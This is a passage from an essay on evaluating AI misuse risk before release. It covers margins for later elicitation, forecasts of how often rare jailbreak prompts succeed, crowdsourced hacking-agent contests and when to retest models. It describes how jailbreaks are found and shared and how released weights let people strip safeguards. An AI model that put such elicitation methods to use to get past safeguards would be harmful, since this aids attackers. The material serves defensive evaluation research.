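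None of these measures work once people have downloaded the weights. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that tests of its safeguards might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released a model's weights. Google DeepMind notes that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguards, but its framework permits an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

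OpenAI requires more before it releases weights. Releasing an existing model's weights calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what evaluators should do when weights will be public. This covers one technique that attackers could use immediately, but not agents that nobody has written yet. If someone writes one after the release, another test can only warn defenders and inform the decision on the next model. These companies' rules also don't bind other developers, such as DeepSeek, whose cheap models most ARTEX attackers chose.

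A test that gives only a lower bound on what people could do with a model may be enough for a hosted model if the developer repeats the test and acts on the results. Before a developer releases weights, evaluators need some upper bound on what people could do with the model for as long as the released copies remain useful.

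## How can evaluators project the spread of know-how?

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on what AI can do, attributes to AISI the view that a benchmark result is meaningful only as a snapshot in time. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs an estimate of how far the result will rise in the months or years after the test. Some methods estimate how good experts will become and others estimate how much of that skill novices will pick up, so evaluators usually need more than one.

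### Adding a margin

The simplest method is to measure what a model can do now and add a margin for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a "safety buffer" in 2023, and METR (2024) included one in an example protocol for testing AI agents. Evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. METR sorts the test tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to about a month of work. The evaluators add up the average success rate at each level to get a total, L, and convert it into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. They then raise this figure to allow for later elicitation and compare it with thresholds chosen in advance.

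One of METR's illustrative agents succeeds 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the time at seven levels of increasing difficulty. These rates add up to an L of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, better prompts and tools added eight percentage points to the success rate. Adding the same margin at each level where this agent sometimes succeeds, capped at 100%, raises L to 3.64 and the horizon to 2.6 hours. If the developer had to act at a threshold of two hours, the agent would cross it only with the margin included.

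It is hard to say how large the margin should be. The eight points came from one team's techniques on a model from 2023, and METR may have inflated the differences between agents by leaving out some groups of tasks on which an earlier agent never succeeded. If a developer's team can't improve a model much in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence against huge gains from modest effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick. General progress with agents may also make the improvement easy later, which is the possibility that matters for the spread of know-how.

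Evaluators can replace part of their guess about how know-how will spread with a measurement. In its guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes failures that reflect a model's limits from "spurious" ones, such as refusing a task or submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Evaluators fix the spurious failures or count them as successes, because a little training or a better scaffold would probably remove them. A novice could also avoid these failures with a borrowed prompt or agent, so the adjusted score allows for some know-how that hasn't spread yet. METR had not tested this classification and called its recommendations informed guesses.

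The protocol covers agents that can cause harm without a person holding them back. METR notes that it wouldn't detect a model whose advice enabled many more people to start a pandemic. A margin on an agent's score can therefore help evaluators assess novices who leave the work to an agent, but it helps little with novices in a laboratory.

### Testing with a stronger attacker

Evaluators can test with people who are already more skilled than novices are likely to become, instead of guessing how much novices will improve. Redwood Research calls such a stand-in a *bounding adversary*, meaning one at least as dangerous as the person it replaces. To choose one, evaluators need to estimate how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how much time they have.

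This method avoids most of the unknowns in the formula for novices' success. Evaluators don't need to know how many novices have a useful package or how well they use it, as long as the package doesn't make them better than the experts. But experts improve too. Redwood Research admits that a developer probably can't find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose later work could make a downloaded model much more dangerous.

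Evaluators can account for the spread of know-how by repeating the test as methods improve if the model is hosted, but for released weights they still have to forecast how much better the experts will get.

### Forecasting better techniques

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such a forecast for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They listed 19 techniques published between 2020 and 2023 and estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to have the same effect. Because techniques help with some tasks more than others, they adjusted the gains to a hypothetical average task. For example, they estimated that web browsing gave a 20-fold gain on question answering but counted it as 8-fold overall.

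They then had to combine the gains, and techniques overlap. They sorted the techniques into five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and training data), worked out a total for each, and ranked the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄). The combined gain was

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

where M represents how well the categories work together. If M is 1, their gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition.

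Their category totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a combined gain of about 1,200 with M at 0.3, about 45,000 with M at 0.6, and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8. The trend over time also depends heavily on M, though less than the combined gain does. Lifland and colleagues found that the combined gain grew tenfold a year with M at 0.6, and between fourfold and fortyfold a year across the values they considered defensible.

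Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They also think that no set of techniques could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which they say keeps the possible gain for that task below 10,000, so the largest totals are hard to believe. Researchers tend to publish results for the tasks on which a technique works best, and many newer techniques use more computation, so part of the trend reflects higher spending.

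Lifland and colleagues recommend experiments that keep the model fixed and measure its performance directly. Evaluators could test a year-old open-weight model with the tools that were public when it was released, then with today's. The difference in performance would show how much a year of public work had added, and evaluators wouldn't need to convert it into training computation. A forecast based on it would still apply only to skilled users, because the tests wouldn't show how many novices had the new tools or could use them.

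### From a few attempts to many

A developer may test a model with a thousand prompts before millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict what will turn up across the much larger number of prompts those people send. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of succeeding on any one try its *elicitation probability*.

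The best prompt found gets better as people try more prompts, even if the average prompt does not. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 works very well. A test of 100 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while 100,000 prompts will probably include about ten.

Jones and colleagues found that the improvement often follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time, so −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about 5% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13%.

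Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten most successful prompts in a small sample and extrapolated. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but an evaluator who looked only at the small sample might have seen no successes.

If 100,000 people each write one prompt and keep it to themselves, most of them have a poor one. Once somebody posts the best, everyone who sees it can use a prompt that works 13% of the time, which gives a 94% chance of at least one success in 20 tries (1 − 0.87²⁰). The best of the evaluators' 1,000 prompts would give only an 18% chance in 20 tries. To project what novices can do with shared jailbreaks, evaluators should therefore count the attempts of the whole community rather than those of one novice.

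The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as the tested ones. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all the prompts from fixed instructions and didn't learn from its failures. Forum members do learn from one another's failures, so the forecasts may be too low for them. On the other hand, people often can't tell a good prompt from a lucky one, and may share one that worked once but will hardly ever work again. The method also requires access to the model's internal probabilities or a lot of repeated sampling, and it doesn't cover improvements from a new scaffold.

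### Testing several kinds of operator

None of these methods measures how much the experts' work helps novices. To measure that, evaluators have to give the work to novices. They could compare novices with only a chat window, novices with the best current public tools, people experienced with AI but not with the subject, and experts in both. The randomised trial proposed earlier would use similar groups.

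For a projection, the most important group to test is novices who are given the best public tools, because their success rate shows what would happen if today's know-how reached everyone. This gives evaluators an upper estimate for existing tools without having to predict how quickly know-how will spread. But someone has to choose the tools, and a specialist will choose better than a novice would. Evaluators could measure how much difference this makes by having some participants search for their own tools.

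The groups also need precise descriptions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write the profile before the test so that they couldn't redefine the attacker after seeing the results, much as medical researchers set out in advance how they will analyse a trial. To account for shared know-how, they should also record which AI tools each group has.

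Developers' current descriptions are often vaguer. Stelling and colleagues cite a framework under which evaluators should match their efforts to the resources of the relevant attackers. They gave the framework 75% on this point because it didn't specify those resources.

### Opening the test to outsiders

An evaluator's own experts may miss what others would find. In 2024, researchers spent five weeks working on a hacking benchmark and reached a 92% success rate with GPT-4o, after others had reported rates of up to 40% with the same model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give this as a reason to open elicitation to competing teams. They and their colleagues at Palisade Research ran AI sections in two hacking competitions in March 2025, with $7,500 in prizes.

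The first competition had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best finished in the top 5%. Of the teams behind those four, one had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, another had spent 17 hours, and Palisade had only given Claude Code a prompt for such contests. The challenges were too easy to separate the best agents, so their equal scores don't show that skill in elicitation hardly mattered.

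The AI teams' results did differ in the second competition, which had more than 8,000 teams and 62 challenges. The team that had spent 500 hours solved 20 challenges and finished in the top 10%. Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five, largely because Palisade hadn't set it up to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade's agents had been the only AI entrants, the organisers would have greatly underestimated what AI could do.

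A contest costs little to run, but organisers can't count on attracting the best people. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although another company and three individuals volunteered. A poor result may mean only that the best people stayed away. Contests also attract skilled people, so they improve the estimate for experts but don't show what novices could do.

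### Deciding when to test again

Every projection becomes less reliable with time, so evaluators need to decide when to replace it with a new test. They can set a date, watch for events that make a new test necessary, or both. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that developers wrongly tie reassessment to training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between tests.

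Their argument concerns agents that repeatedly revise their own work. If the quality of the work has a maximum, the gains from each revision must eventually shrink towards zero. But a new tool may allow changes that the agent couldn't make before. For example, an agent that writes a script to test one part of a program separately can then try repairs it previously couldn't check. On this view, an unchanged model limits how good the agent can eventually become, but the agent may still improve suddenly before reaching that limit.

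This is a hypothesis, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose to test it by adding features to a scaffold one at a time while keeping the model fixed, but they haven't run the experiment. They did find that running more copies of similar agents has limits. When they ran 30 agents built on one family of models, every round included at least one task that none of them completed. Evaluators might therefore pay more attention to a public tool that gives agents a new ability than to one that only runs more of them. This rule will cause false alarms, because many new abilities will turn out not to matter.

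The spread of ARTEX shows how much the choice of warning sign matters. At least one attacker seems to have had it within about three weeks of its release, but an evaluator who waited for incident reports would have lost at least ten weeks. Counts of downloads and forum posts may rise sooner, but neither measures use well.

The best time to rerun automated tests is when a capable new tool is released. Incident reports can still help check assumptions, such as when an untrained attacker does something that the novices in the trial could not. For a hosted model, Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability among real users' prompts, which would show how close the model is to giving a dangerous answer before it gives one.

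### A worked example

Suppose a developer must decide whether to offer a new model only from its own servers or to release the weights. The numbers in this example are invented. The task is to break into a simulated company network within a day, and the developer's level of concern is a 20% success rate among novices. The evaluators use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so they don't have to forecast jailbreaks.

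The evaluators' own experts succeed 26% of the time, and an outside contest raises this to 30%. This is above 20%, so the expert test can't clear the model, and the evaluators recruit novices. With only a chat window, 4% of novices succeed. Of 400 novices given the best public agent, 44 (11%) succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.3% to 14.4%. With only 100 novices, the upper bound would have been almost 19%. A survey suggests that a fifth of novices already use such an agent, so the current estimate for all novices is 5.4% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 11%).

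To project this forward, the evaluators look at a similar open-weight model from a year earlier. Newer public tools have raised the experts' success rate with it by 20 percentage points, and the evaluators assume that the new model will improve at the same speed. For a cautious estimate, they also assume that every novice has the latest agent and that the true success rate with today's agent is 14.4%, the top of the interval. Novices then get 40% of the experts' advantage, because 14.4 − 4 is 40% of 30 − 4.

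After six months, experts would succeed 40% of the time and novices 18.4% (4 + 0.4 × 36). Novices would reach 20% after a little over eight months. The lowest estimate assumes that nothing changes, which leaves novices at 5.4%. The evaluators' report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of test | 4 January |
| Current estimate | 5% of all novices succeed; 11% with the best public agent |
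| Projected range for 4 July | 5% to 18% |
| Expiry date | 4 July |
| Events that void the estimate earlier | A public agent with which experts succeed more than 40% of the time; a large fall in the price of running the model; a change to the model or permission to fine-tune it; an incident in which a novice does what the tested novices could not |

The cautious estimate assumes that experts will reach 40%, the figure in the last row, by July. If they reach it in March, the projection has already failed. The July expiry date leaves about two months to run a new test before novices would pass the level of concern on the cautious estimate.

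This report could support offering the model from the developer's servers if the developer tests it again by July, but it would not support releasing the weights. The developer couldn't withdraw the released copies, and if the trend continued for two years, experts would succeed 70% of the time and novices about 30%. A two-year projection from one year of data is very uncertain, which is a reason not to make an irreversible decision.

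### Objections

The size of the margin is a guess. If the older model had gained 40 points in a year instead of 20, the estimate in the example would have lasted about four months instead of eight. Anthropic gave up its fixed sixfold buffer because it couldn't justify a precise figure. But evaluators who leave out the margin are assuming that nobody will improve on their methods, which is a less plausible guess.

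Evaluators can at least check how good their guesses were. METR recommends that they state in writing that they believe the margin is large enough. Another team then tries to beat their result, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. After a few rounds, the evaluators would know how wrong they tend to be and could use that to set the next margin. The first few margins would still rest mostly on judgement, so evaluators should publish their reasoning and let others repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

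Another objection is that treating every user as an expert exaggerates the risk and wastes effort. In the example, experts succeed almost three times as often as novices with the best agent. The exaggeration would probably be greater in laboratory work, because people can't download manual skill. If a developer restricted every model that an expert could misuse, many legitimate users would lose access for little benefit.

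This is a good reason not to report the expert result as the risk from novices, but the expert test is still worth running first. If experts score below the level of concern, even after evaluators add a margin for later improvement, evaluators can skip the expensive novice trial. If experts exceed that level, the trial measures how much of their success novices can reproduce. The evaluators in the example needed the novice trial only because the experts had reached 30%.

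The hardest objection to answer is that public elicitation work spreads the know-how it is meant to measure. A contest pays people to build better hacking agents, and the winners may publish them. The team that did best in both of Palisade's contests described its agent in a public paper soon afterwards, and Petrov and Volkov summarised how several other agents worked.

Organisers can reduce this risk by using artificial challenges, keeping the winning agents private and publishing only the scores. A hacking contest probably adds little to what is already public. Petrov and Volkov note that hundreds of such competitions take place every year, and companies improve their coding agents for commercial reasons anyway. Dangerous work in biology has no comparable public competitions, so a contest there could spread techniques that few people would otherwise have seen. Evaluators in that field should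 work privately with vetted specialists, even though a smaller group will probably miss some improvements that an open contest would reveal.
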